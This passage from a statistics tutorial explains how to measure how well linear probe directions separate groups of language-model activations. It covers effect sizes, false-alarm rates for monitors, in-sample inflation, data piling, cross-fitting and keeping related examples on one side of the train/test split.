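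A single outlier can also lower d sharply without making the groups overlap. Suppose the positive examples are instead at 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10, all above the negative group. The gap is now 6, each group has a variance of 2, and d is 4.2. If the 10 becomes 70, the gap grows to 16, but the pooled standard deviation rises from 1.4 to 18, and d falls to 0.9. AUROC stays at 1 because every positive example still projects higher than every negative one. A histogram would show two compact groups and one stray point.

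A single outlier can distort d just as badly in a large sample. With n examples in each group, raising one positive example's projection without limit drives d towards √(2/n), whatever d was before. For 500 examples per group, that is about 0.06. If the outlier comes from a mistake, such as recording the activation over the wrong token, the researcher can correct it. An outlier from a genuine input belongs in the data, and the published result should mention it.

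Converting d into an AUROC or an overlap with the normal formulas cannot reveal such problems, because the converted figures add no information. *Not normal*, a simulation study, varied the difference in means, the ratio of the variances, the skewness and the sample size. It found that the indices derived from d behaved much like d, but an overlap index measured directly from the data gave a different description when the distributions were not normal.

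### A spread close to zero

Since d has no upper limit, a very small standard deviation can make it very large. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, reported a d of 10.98, though for classification scores, not activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to sort 200 news articles into four categories. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed articles and wrongly assigned ones, rose from 0.525 with no worked examples in the prompt to 0.866 with two.

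Dwivedi and Soni warned readers not to take the 10.98 literally. They attributed it partly to near-zero variance when the prompt contained no examples, because the model then failed very consistently. They advised reading the effect as "so large that the normal-distribution model is inapplicable".

Their other figures suggest a different explanation. Dividing the improvement of 0.341 by the d of 10.98 gives a standard deviation of 0.031. The model classifies each article either correctly or incorrectly, so when it gets about half of them right, the standard deviation across articles is close to its maximum of 0.5. If we treat F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, dividing the improvement by the standard deviation across articles would give a d of only about 0.8.

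A denominator of 0.031 is much closer to the uncertainty in the F1 score. Dwivedi and Soni's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.033 without examples and 0.023 with two. Their result for GPT-4o-mini fits this explanation, since the improvement had a d of 2.14 but was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). With 200 articles per condition, a true d of 2.14 would give a t statistic of about 21, which would be highly significant. The published d is therefore probably closer to a t statistic, which grows with sample size, than to a separation score.

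A simpler reason for projections to have almost no spread is that the activations in each group all come from the same word. Suppose every positive prompt ends in "Yes", every negative prompt ends in "No", and a researcher records the activation over that last word. Before the first layer, the activation is the word's entry in the lookup table, so each group is a single point. The standard deviation is zero and d is infinite, although the direction only separates two words. A few layers later, the spread may still be small and the score huge. An unusually high d is a good reason to print the gap and the standard deviation separately and to check how much the same activations vary in other directions.

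### Paired prompts

In the previous section, the score for matched pairs came out higher than d because partners resemble each other. To derive the formula that links the two scores, write each projection as its group mean plus two independent parts. Both members of a pair share one part, such as the effect of their topic, which has variance τ² across pairs. Each member also has a part of its own, with variance ω². Both groups then have variance

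σ² = τ² + ω²,

so differences between topics widen the two groups equally and lower d. The correlation between partners is ρ = τ² / (τ² + ω²).

Subtracting one partner from the other removes the shared part. The variance of the differences is ω² + ω² = 2ω², which equals 2σ²(1 − ρ). The mean difference is still dσ, so

paired score = dσ / √[2σ²(1 − ρ)] = d / √[2(1 − ρ)].

With a d of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the paired score is 1/√0.2, or 2.2. The paired score is higher than d whenever the correlation is above 0.5.

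The paired score compares each positive example with its own partner. If the differences are normally distributed, a paired score of 2.2 means that the positive example projects higher in Φ(2.2), or about 99%, of pairs. This conversion has no √2 because the score's denominator is already the standard deviation of a difference.

The unpaired d compares examples from different pairs, where the positive example projects higher only 76% of the time. That is the relevant figure for a monitor that reads single inputs. Braun calculated d′ from the two lists of projections without using the pairing, so his scores are unpaired.

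### Detecting something rare

Even a high AUROC can be inadequate when positive examples are rare, because a small fraction of a very large negative group is still a lot of inputs. Suppose a monitor has a d of 3 and must catch 95% of the positive examples. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie above the point 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The threshold therefore has to be 3 − 1.645 = 1.355 standard deviations above the negative mean, and the false-positive rate is

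1 − Φ(1.355) = 8.8%.

If one input in a thousand is positive, 100,000 inputs contain 100 positives. The monitor catches 95 of them, but despite its AUROC of 0.98 it also raises about 8,760 false alarms, or 92 for every true detection.

| d | False-positive rate at 95% detection | False alarms in 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 36,100 |
| 3 | 8.8% | 8,760 |
| 4 | 0.93% | 925 |
| 5 | 0.04% | 40 |

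This monitor would need a d of about 4.75 to have no more false alarms than real detections. A monitor that passes its alarms to a second, more careful check could use a lower d.

These rates depend on the far tail of the negative distribution, where the normal model is least trustworthy. Suppose both groups are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and means 5 apart, except that the projections of 1% of the negative examples have the same distribution as those of the positive ones. These exceptions might be news articles about the thing the monitor is meant to catch. With groups of equal size, the d of the whole dataset is 4.7, which under the normal model would imply a false-positive rate of 0.12% at 95% detection. The real rate is 0.99%, about eight times as high. The problem is hard to detect from the AUROC, which is still 0.995.

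Researchers who plan to deploy a monitor should therefore choose the threshold first, then count the false positives on a large set of ordinary inputs. A few hundred negative examples are too few to measure a false positive rate of one in 10,000, because they would probably produce no false positives.

### When to report other statistics

Across Braun's 36 datasets, d′ correlated significantly with three other measures of separation, namely AUROC, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the overlap coefficient. On ordinary data, the four measures will often rank directions in a similar order, but their results differ when the groups' distributions have unusual shapes.

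AUROC is worth adding to almost any report of d. It requires only sorting the projections and counting pairs, and it depends on the order of the values, not on how extreme they are. If the counted AUROC differs noticeably from Φ(d/√2), the groups are not both normal with equal spread, and the histogram needs a closer look.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that lie below the same point. It is useful when the direction will serve as a detector with one threshold. If positive examples project higher, the statistic is normally the most by which the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate. In that case, if the statistic is K, the best single threshold has a balanced accuracy of (1 + K)/2.

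The overlap coefficient is also useful when no single threshold can separate the groups. Suppose the six negative examples stay at 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the positive examples lie on both sides of them, at −9, −8, −7, 11, 12 and 13. Both means are 2, so d is 0, and AUROC is 0.5, the chance level. Yet the groups do not overlap, and a rule with two thresholds would sort them perfectly.

| Example | d | AUROC | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Overlap |
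|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal spreads, 900 and 100 examples | 2.2 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Half the positives among the negatives | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One positive outlier at 70 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positives on both sides of the negatives | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The drawback of the overlap coefficient is that it depends on how much researchers smooth their estimates of the two density curves. The small examples in the table use bins one unit wide. If the bins were so narrow that no two projections shared one, the overlap would be zero for any dataset.

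## Why the score is inflated on the data that chose the direction

The error rates in the previous section assume that the researcher fixed the direction before projecting the examples. But researchers often compute a direction from labelled activations and then measure d on the same activations. This in-sample score is usually too high, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. The formulas below are derived from a simple statistical model, and published theory and simulations support some of them.

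### Two groups that do not differ

Suppose n positive and n negative examples all come from the same normal distribution, so the labels are unrelated to the data. Let C be the distribution's covariance matrix. Its trace, tr C, is the total variance over all coordinates.

The mean of n examples still varies from sample to sample, with covariance C/n. The two group means vary independently, so their difference has covariance 2C/n, and its squared length is on average

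2 tr C / n.

The difference-in-means direction v points exactly along this chance difference. The in-sample projection gap is therefore its full length.

The variance of the projections along v is vᵀCv. Chance differences tend to lie in the directions where the activations vary most, so this variance is higher than the average variance per coordinate. It comes to about tr(C²) / tr C. Dividing the squared gap by the variance gives

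d² ≈ (2/n) × (tr C)² / tr(C²).

The second factor is the effective dimension, r. For two equal groups with no real difference, then,

in-sample d ≈ √(2r / n).

With 4,096 independent coordinates of equal variance, r is 4,096. For 50 examples per group, the in-sample score is √(8192/50), or about 12.8. A histogram would show two clusters almost 13 standard deviations apart, although both groups came from the same distribution. If r is 50, the score for the same group size is about 1.4.

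The expected projection gap on new examples is zero. Both groups have the same mean, so they have the same mean projection along any direction chosen without looking at those examples.

The difference arises because each training example helps to determine the direction. In the round case, where every coordinate has a variance of 1, the dot product of a positive example with itself is about 4,096. The example makes up 1/50 of its group's mean, so its own contribution raises its projection by 4,096/50, or about 82. Scaling v to length 1 divides this by 12.8, the length of the mean difference, which leaves a shift of 6.4 standard deviations. Each negative example is shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction, and together the two shifts account for the whole gap. New examples did not contribute to the means, so their projections are not shifted in this way.

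A significance test on the training projections does not correct for this inflation. With n examples in each group, t equals d√(n/2), so even when the groups do not really differ, t is about √r, regardless of n. If r is 50, t is about 7, which would be overwhelming evidence by a standard t table.

If the groups differ in size, 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ replaces 2/n, so the smaller group largely determines the inflation. For matched pairs whose partners have correlation ρ in every direction, the shared variation cancels and the score is √[2r(1 − ρ)/n], so a correlation of 0.9 cuts the inflation by about two thirds.

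### How many dimensions real activations use

The effective dimension is also called the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, then

r = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The value of r is k when k directions share the variance equally and the rest have none. The two elongated clouds from earlier sections are two-dimensional, and each has variances of 9 and 1 along its two axes, so r is 100/82, or about 1.2.

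| Effective dimension r | Chance d, 50 per group | Chance d, 500 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 4,096 | 12.8 | 4.0 |

Measured participation ratios are usually far below the number of coordinates. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models of the same type as GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The participation ratio fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more in the last layer. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports an average of about 52 for vision models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Larger models need not have a larger r. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers 18 language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and the participation ratios of the subspaces it constructs do not rise with model width.

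A few coordinates with very high variance can lower r drastically. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 1,000 and the others have a variance of 1. Then r is about 26. Standardising the coordinates before computing the direction raises r to 4,096, and raises the chance score for 50 examples per group from roughly 1 to 12.8. Standardising can improve a direction, as it did for the elongated clouds, but it can also make the in-sample score much less trustworthy.

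*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses a related count that adds up the squared activation in each coordinate. It finds about 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers of one design. This count ignores correlations between coordinates, so it cannot be lower than the participation ratio of the same uncentred data and may be much higher. The count also describes activations inside the MLP blocks, not the running sum that those blocks add their output to.

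Estimating r from a small sample introduces another error. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, showed that the usual estimate obeys approximately

1 / estimate ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/r,

where P is the number of inputs and Q the number of coordinates recorded. In a language model the researcher can record every coordinate, so the number of inputs is normally the limit. If the true r is 500, 100 inputs give an estimate of about 83. A researcher with 50 examples per group would then expect a chance score of 1.8, when the correct figure is 4.5. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over products of distinct inputs, so that no input is multiplied by itself.

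They applied the method to a Llama 3 model with 4,096 coordinates, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. Dimensionality rose towards the middle layers and then fell, whereas Oskin found a dip in the middle. The two studies used different models and texts, so r from one paper is a poor predictor of the inflation in another. The relevant r also describes variation within the two groups, so a narrow set of prompts may have a lower r than ordinary text at the same layer.

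### Adding a real difference

Now suppose the groups do differ. Let the true means be D standard deviations apart, and let the noise be spherical, with variance 1 in each of p coordinates. The measured difference between the means is the true difference plus a chance difference. The chance part has a squared length of about 2p/n and is nearly perpendicular to the true part, because in thousands of dimensions two unrelated directions almost always are. By Pythagoras' theorem,

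in-sample d ≈ √(D² + 2p/n).

For new examples, only the true difference counts. Its projection onto the estimated direction is D times the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated directions. That cosine is D / √(D² + 2p/n), so

held-out d ≈ D² / √(D² + 2p/n).

Multiplying the two scores gives D². Chance differences thus raise one score and lower the other by the same factor.

| Examples per group (D = 3, p = 4,096) | In-sample d | Held-out d | Angle to the true direction |
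|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.1 | 0.7 | 77° |
| 500 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 53° |
| 5,000 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 23° |

With 50 examples per group, the in-sample score of 13.1 is barely above the 12.8 that meaningless labels would produce. As the sample grows, the in-sample score falls while the direction gets better. Someone comparing in-sample scores from datasets of different sizes could therefore wrongly conclude that the smallest dataset produced the best direction.

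Held-out d divided by in-sample d estimates the squared cosine of the angle. In the first row, this ratio is 0.68/13.1 = 0.052, so the cosine is about 0.23 and the angle is about 77 degrees. A single small test set gives only a rough estimate because the held-out score is noisy with few examples.

Published theory agrees with the cosine formula. Jung (2016), in *Continuum directions for supervised dimension reduction*, derived the angle as the number of coordinates grows while the number of examples stays fixed. He assumed normal data whose variance does not concentrate in a few directions, and a mean difference whose length grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. His result reduces to the angle above when both groups have the same size and each coordinate has unit noise.

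We can check the held-out formula against his simulations. He drew 50 training examples per group with independent coordinates and a D of 3, then measured how often a classifier misclassified new examples. The predicted error in the table is Φ(−d/2), where d is the held-out value.

| Coordinates | In-sample d (derived) | Held-out d (derived) | Predicted error | Simulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
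| 200 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| 400 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 18.4% | 19.3% |
| 800 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 24.1% | 24.1% |

The simulated figures are averages over 100 repetitions for distance-weighted discrimination, a relative of the support vector machine. Jung did not list results for the plain difference in means, so the test is indirect, but the two methods should find similar directions when the noise is spherical. As the number of coordinates quadruples, the error on new examples rises from 14% to 24%, while the in-sample score calculated from the formula rises from 4.1 to 6.4.

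Jung also proved that classification can become perfect even though the estimated direction stays at a fixed angle from the true one, because held-out d is D times the cosine of that angle. If D is 20, a direction 60 degrees away from the true one still has a held-out score of 10. A high held-out score is good evidence that the direction separates the groups, but it does not show that the estimate is close to the true mean difference.

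### When the noise is uneven

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Write δ for the true difference between the means. The same steps with a general covariance matrix give

in-sample d ≈ (‖δ‖² + 2 tr C/n) / √(δᵀCδ + 2 tr(C²)/n)

and

held-out d ≈ ‖δ‖² / √(δᵀCδ + 2 tr(C²)/n).

If the variance along δ equals tr(C²)/tr C, the typical variance along a chance difference, these formulas reduce to the spherical ones with r in place of p. For a D of 3, an r of 50 and 50 examples per group, the in-sample score is 3.3 and the held-out score is 2.7. This gap is much less worrying than the one in the first row of the earlier table.

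A concept scores worse when it lies along a low-variance direction. Suppose the variance along δ is a tenth of the typical value, and the groups are still three standard deviations apart along δ. The real gap is then small compared with chance gaps in noisier directions. The in-sample score is 2.0 and the held-out score is 0.6, both below the true 3. Their product no longer equals D², because the spread differs between the estimated and true directions. Dividing the held-out score by the in-sample score still gives the squared cosine, because both scores have the same spread in the denominator and it cancels.

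Both formulas approximate the average of a ratio by the ratio of two averages. This works well when many directions contribute to the variance, but when one or two dominate, the chance score can differ greatly from sample to sample. The derivation also assumes independent examples. Fifty prompts made by lightly rewording five originals contain much less information than 50 separate prompts, so n overstates the effective sample size and the formulas understate the inflation. Finally, the calculation is simple for normal data because the sample means are independent of the sample covariances. Skewed or heavy-tailed activations can break that independence.

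*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes a published theory of the same classifier, which assigns a new example to the nearer of two average activations. One noise term in the theory is inversely proportional to the number of examples times the participation ratio. The theory's predicted error rates matched those measured on ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and on recordings from monkey visual cortex.

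Li and colleagues conclude that a higher dimension *helps* when examples are few. Their result differs from the formulas above because they hold a different quantity fixed, the distance between the means relative to the overall size of a group. Spreading that size over more directions leaves less noise along any one of them, so D rises. The spherical formula holds D itself fixed, so extra dimensions only add chance differences. A researcher comparing two layers therefore cannot tell from r alone which will give the better direction.

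### Data piling

A difference in means has a finite in-sample score because its calculation doesn't use the spread within each group. A method designed to reduce that spread can score far higher on its training data.

Suppose the data are three points in a plane, A at (0, 0), B at (4, 2) and C at (1, 3). If A and B are positive and C is negative, projecting onto a line perpendicular to AB puts A and B both at 0 and C at about 2.2. If A and C are positive instead, a line perpendicular to AC gives those two the same projection. Some direction does this for whichever two points share a label.

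The argument extends to any number of dimensions. To project all the training examples in one group to one chosen value and all those in the other group to another, we solve N equations of the form w · h + b = y, one per example. There are p + 1 unknowns: the p coordinates of w and the constant b. If p is at least N − 1 and the points are in general position (with no accidental alignments, such as three points on one line), a solution exists for every possible labelling. The spread within each group is then zero, so d is infinite. Statisticians call this data piling. It can happen with 100 activations of 4,096 coordinates each, because p is then far larger than N − 1.

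*Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a version of this for a model of classification with random noise. When the noise spans at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, some direction almost surely places every example on the side of its observed label, at exactly the same margin. Jung gives a real example, using measurements of 2,530 genes from 56 lung cancer patients. At the most strongly supervised setting of his method, all patients with the same cancer subtype fell on a single point.

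Many directions pile the data. The maximal data piling direction, introduced by Ahn and Marron in 2010, puts the two piles furthest apart. It is what remains of the difference between the group means after removing every component along which training examples vary within their groups. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, showed that it is the only piling direction in the space spanned by the differences between training points.

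This direction can be close to the difference in means. In the case with 50 meaningless examples per group and 4,096 equal coordinates, the examples vary within their groups along only 98 dimensions. Removing those dimensions leaves √(3998/4096), or 98.8%, of the length of the mean difference. The gap shrinks from 12.8 to 12.6, but the spread falls from 1 to 0. Turning the direction by about nine degrees therefore changes the in-sample score from 12.8 to infinity. If the groups really differed, with a D of 3, the held-out score would be about 0.7 along either direction.

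The two directions can behave very differently when the noise is uneven. Kim, Ahn and Jung (2022) note in *Double Data Piling for Heterogeneous Covariance Models* that new examples generally do not pile along the maximal data piling direction, and that this direction has a reputation for generalising poorly because it depends heavily on the training data. In their analysis, new examples do pile if the mean difference grows quickly enough with the number of coordinates and no small set of directions dominates the noise, because their spread then becomes negligible compared with the gap. If a few directions do dominate, new examples spread out along them. Kim and colleagues recover piling on new data by removing the dominant directions that the two groups share.

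### Which probes come close to piling

Jung proved that, with more coordinates than examples, linear discriminant analysis using the inverse of C + λI approaches the maximal data piling direction as λ shrinks towards zero, and the difference in means as λ grows. A common way to avoid the inversion problem without λ is to use a pseudoinverse of the within-group covariance, but this discards the part of the mean difference that lies where the training examples show no within-group variation, which in high dimensions is nearly all of it. In Jung's simulations with independent coordinates, the pseudoinverse version misclassified 30% to 40% of new examples, compared with 14% to 24% for distance-weighted discrimination.

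Support vector machines behave similarly. The hard-margin version finds the maximum-margin separator, which unpenalised logistic regression also approaches. Carmichael and Marron proved that this separator's direction is the maximal data piling direction of its support vectors, the examples that lie exactly on the margin. The other examples can lie further from the boundary, so the whole dataset need not pile. According to *The classification for High-dimension low-sample size data* (Shen, Er and Yin, 2020), all the training examples become support vectors as the number of coordinates grows with the sample size fixed. The in-sample spread then disappears for the whole dataset.

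Language model probes often work under these conditions. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each and found that a linear boundary could divide the training examples without error in 152 of the 168 cases. With perfect separation, a probe with too weak a penalty can keep raising its confidence on the training set, though perfect separation alone doesn't imply piling.

Regularisation limits this, provided the penalty is large on the scale of the activations. Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of w. For meaningless labels, spherical noise with variance σ² per coordinate, and many more coordinates than examples, a similar derivation gives

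in-sample d ≈ √(2p/n) × (1 + pσ²/λ).

The second factor is large unless λ is comparable to the total variance, pσ². *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a probe fitted with λ = 1 to activations from 24 politically sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls, then scored on the same 48 prompts. The paper notes that such a classifier has far more capacity than it needs to separate any two distinct groups. For Qwen3-8B, one of the models tested, the activations have 4,096 coordinates. If the noise in that model were spherical, with the variance of 0.01 per coordinate that Sadeghi and Becker found in their LLaMA model, the total variance would be 41 and meaningless labels would give an in-sample d of about 780.

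Raising λ without limit reduces this to 18.5, the chance score for a difference in means with 24 examples per group. Carmichael and Marron found that a support vector machine's direction also becomes exactly the difference in means when the groups are the same size and the penalty on margin violations is low enough. Regularisation therefore prevents piling, but even at its strongest it leaves the inflation that comes from estimating the means.

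### Why the trace ratio suffers less

For independent groups with no real difference, the squared distance between the group means averages 2 tr C/n. The trace ratio divides this by the groups' total variances, which add up to 2 tr C, so the ratio is about

1/n.

The chance value doesn't depend on the effective dimension, because the chance differences and the variance in the denominator both add up over all the coordinates. With 50 examples per group, the chance value is 0.02 whether the model has 10 coordinates or 10,000.

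The absolute error is small, but the true value may be even smaller. With 4,096 equal coordinates and a D of 3, the true trace ratio is 9/8192, or 0.0011. With n = 50 examples per group, chance would add an average of 1/n, or 0.02, which is 18 times the true value. Subtracting 1/n removes this bias on average. For Henry's S(l), which is the square root of twice the trace ratio, the chance value is √(2/n), or 0.2 with 50 examples per group.

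Researchers often use a ratio of this kind to choose a layer. *Truth is Universal* (2024), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, takes its activations from layer 13 of Mistral-7B, where the ratio peaks. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. Its version measures each group mean's distance from the overall mean, which halves the numerator, so the chance value is 1/(2n).

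The chance value is the same on average at every layer, so it cannot by itself produce a systematic peak, although random fluctuations are larger where r is low. The chance value of the in-sample d, by contrast, rises with r. In Oskin's models, an increase in r from 10 to 70 would raise it from 0.6 to 1.7 for 50 examples per group. In-sample d could therefore rise steadily towards the output, as if the concept were becoming clearer, even if the labels were random.

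### Other ways to use the data twice

Computing a direction and scoring it on the same examples is circular. Jung describes a related problem, "double-dipping", in which an analyst uses the labels to reduce the number of dimensions and then uses them again to train a classifier. He warns that in high-dimensional data, small signals can sway the whole analysis and lead to findings that later studies cannot replicate.

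Plots can exaggerate separation in the same way. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) mentions the practice of training a linear classifier on a network's hidden states and plotting the projections. If the plotted examples were also used to train the classifier, two clean clusters may reflect only the number of dimensions. Braun's plots of linear discriminant directions used data with more than enough dimensions for complete piling.

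Selecting the best of several scores also inflates the result, even if no direction was fitted to the examples being scored. Suppose a researcher computes a direction at each of 32 layers, scores every one on new examples, and reports the highest score. If there is no real difference between the groups, each score has an expected value of zero and a standard error of about √(2/n), where n is the number of new examples per group. With 50 per group, the standard error is 0.2. The highest of 32 independent scores is on average about 2.1 standard errors above zero, which gives a d of about 0.4. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation would be smaller, but still above zero. Using the same scores to choose the token position, the method for computing the direction or the rule for excluding outliers adds to the inflation.

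This excess is far smaller than the inflation from fitting a direction, and it matters most when the reported effect is weak. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) handles both problems by scoring its directions on held-out statements and comparing the result with a permutation null that accounts for the choice of the best layer.

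## Measuring on held-out data, and how much data is enough

Scoring the direction on new examples avoids the inflation derived above, provided those examples had no influence on the direction. Researchers therefore set some examples aside before they compute anything. The held-out score can still be inflated if related examples end up on both sides of the split, or if a researcher uses the test scores to choose a layer. It also has sampling error, which determines how many examples a study needs.

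### Split, fit, freeze, project

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a fitting part and a test part, keeping related examples together.
2. Compute the direction from the fitting part alone.
3. Choose the sign that makes the positive group project higher in the fitting part, then save the direction and leave it unchanged.
4. Project the test examples onto the saved direction, and compute the two means, the pooled standard deviation and d from those projections.

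Computing the direction includes every calculation that depends on the data, such as standardising coordinates, choosing λ or setting a rule for outliers. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent a patient's diabetes risk. They standardised the test examples using each coordinate's mean and standard deviation from the training examples.

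The standard deviation in d must come from the held-out projections. If the training examples in each group project to nearly the same value, their standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing a held-out gap by it would give an enormous score.

Fixing the sign in advance matters most for weak effects. If the groups do not differ and the test part has 50 examples per group, held-out d averages zero, but its absolute value averages about 0.16, which could be mistaken for a weak effect.

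### Cross-fitting when data are scarce

A researcher with 60 examples per group may not want to reserve half of them for testing. Cross-fitting uses every example both to compute a direction and to measure the gap. The researcher divides the data into, say, five equal folds, computes a direction from four of them and projects the fifth onto it. Repeating this for each fold gives every example a projection onto a direction computed without it.

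Liu and colleagues split the records of 768 patients into five folds. For each fold, they computed a difference-in-means direction from the other four and projected the held-out patients onto it, then averaged the five AUROCs. The AUROC for actual diabetes status levelled off at 0.81–0.83, about the same as standard classifiers achieve on the dataset. For another analysis they used leave-one-out cross-fitting, projecting each patient onto a direction estimated from all the others.

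Merging the projections from different folds into one list can lower d, because each fold has its own direction. Activations usually have a large average component that both groups share, and a slight change in the direction changes how much this component adds to the projections. Suppose the average activation has a length of 100, and its cosine with the direction is 0.02 in one fold and 0.05 in another. Projections in the second fold are then 3 units higher for both groups. If each fold has a gap of 3 and a within-group standard deviation of 1, d is 3 in both. Merging the two folds raises the within-group standard deviation to 1.8, and d falls to 1.7.

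*Beyond Fixed Directions* removes most of this shift by subtracting the mean activation of the training folds before projecting. Differences in scale can remain, especially if the directions do not have length 1 or each fold is standardised separately. Computing d within each fold and averaging the results avoids both problems.

The spread of the five scores is only a rough guide to the uncertainty of their average, because any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. Cross-fitting also evaluates five directions, none of which is exactly the one the researcher will use. Recomputing the direction on all the data usually gives a slightly better one but leaves no examples to test it on. Averaging the directions from the five folds, as *No Answer Needed* (2025) does before comparing directions from different datasets, also leaves no test examples, because every example has contributed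 to the average.

### When related examples cross the split

A random split works only if the examples are independent. The examples in datasets for finding directions rarely are, because researchers build these datasets from matched pairs and templates.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on NQ-Swap, a dataset that pairs two versions of each example, one with text that agrees with the known answer and one with text that contains a substituted answer. When Yen split the activations at random, many pairs were divided between the training and held-out sets, and held-out accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Keeping each pair in the same set raised it to 0.56.

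Accuracy fell below chance because the two versions have similar activations but opposite labels. A probe that had memorised features of one version gave the same label to the other. Paraphrases normally share a label, so they raise accuracy instead.

The formulas for chance differences give the size of both effects. Suppose the labels are meaningless, so the correct d is zero, and every test example has one relative in the fitting data, with correlation ρ between the two. Held-out d is then about −ρ√(2r/n) if relatives have opposite labels and +ρ√(2r/n) if they have the same label, where r is the effective dimension and n is the number of fitting examples per group. With r = 50, n = 50 and ρ = 0.9, d is about −1.3 for split pairs and +1.3 for split paraphrases.

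A similar puzzle arose with the truth datasets from Marks and Tegmark. Marks's 2024 forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* led to a discussion of probes with accuracies below 50%. The probes used about 1,500 statements from "cities" and another 1,500 from "neg_cities", which contains the same statements with "not" added. They were trained on a random 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest.

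Commenters traced the low accuracies to the balance of the data. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and eight of them go into training. If those eight include all five true statements, the two left for testing are both false, and a probe that learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. Because the statements about each country are evenly split, a training set with mostly true statements about a country leaves mostly false ones for testing, or the reverse.

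Each negated statement is also connected to its original, because it has the opposite label. If the two datasets are split independently, a test statement's negated version has an 80% chance of being in the training data.

One commenter suggested drawing both sets from the full data with replacement. This removes the forced imbalance, but it allows the same statement to appear in both sets. A stricter remedy is to assign each country to one set, along with all the statements about its cities and their negations. False statements complicate this, because "The city of Baghdad is in China" belongs with both Iraq and China.

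*Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a benchmark for matching companies with their parent companies, handles the same kind of overlap by merging all families that share a company or a name, then assigning each merged group to one side of the split. Merging the city statements this way could link nearly every country into a single group.

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) instead divides the vocabulary first, then discards any example that contains words from both sides. On the cities data, this would keep all the true statements. If the researcher put 20% of the countries in the test part and the false countries were random, about 32% of the false statements would cross the split and be discarded. The researcher would then need to rebalance the remaining data.

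Sentences built from templates also need to be split carefully. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) builds sentences from 340 contexts, such as a profession in a particular sentence frame. Its cross-validation keeps each context within one fold, so two sentences that differ only in a word such as "man" or "woman" are never separated. The paper also uses paraphrased sentences to test whether the results depend on the regular templates.

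Exact duplicates can be harder to notice. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a control in which a probe had to tell apart two models fine-tuned on random data splits unrelated to honesty. The probe's AUROC was suspiciously close to 1. A pairwise comparison found bit-identical activations in both the training and test folds. Putting all copies of each activation in the same fold removed the leak.

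An automatic check before scoring catches many such errors. The corporate benchmark's code stops with an error if any family, company, name or duplicate pair appears in both the fitting and test parts. For activations, a researcher can look up each test example's nearest neighbour in the fitting part and read the closest matches.

How broadly to group examples when splitting the data depends on the claim. Liu and colleagues showed each model the same patient under dozens of prompt wordings and cost settings. They kept all of each patient's activations in one fold, so their AUROC applies to new patients. A claim about new wordings would require holding out wordings as well.

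### Choosing a layer is part of the fitting

If you report the layer with the highest held-out score, you have used the test data for fitting. When no layer separates the groups, the highest score among 32 independent layers is on average about two standard errors above zero, as calculated in the previous section. Taking absolute values raises this to about 2.3.

The bias persists when the groups really differ, unless one layer is clearly better than the rest. Suppose eight layers all have a true d of 3, and the researcher scores each on 50 new examples per group. Each score then has a standard error of 0.29, and the highest of the eight would be up to about 0.4 too high on average, depending on how similar the layers' errors are.

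A third split keeps the data used to choose the layer separate from the data used to score the direction. With 300 examples per group, a researcher could compute directions on 150, choose the layer on 50 and score the chosen direction once on the remaining 100. Nested cross-validation achieves the same separation with less data. Within each outer training set, the researcher chooses the layer by a second round of cross-validation, then scores the resulting direction on the outer test fold. The chosen layer may differ between outer folds, and the amount of variation indicates how stable the choice is. Once the activations are stored, repeating these calculations for a difference in means takes little compute.

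The examples used to choose the layer should resemble those the direction will be applied to. Yen's probes classified held-out NQ-Swap examples with an accuracy of 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. Yen then applied them to telling whether the model had corrected or copied a deliberately altered year in a biography, where the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28.

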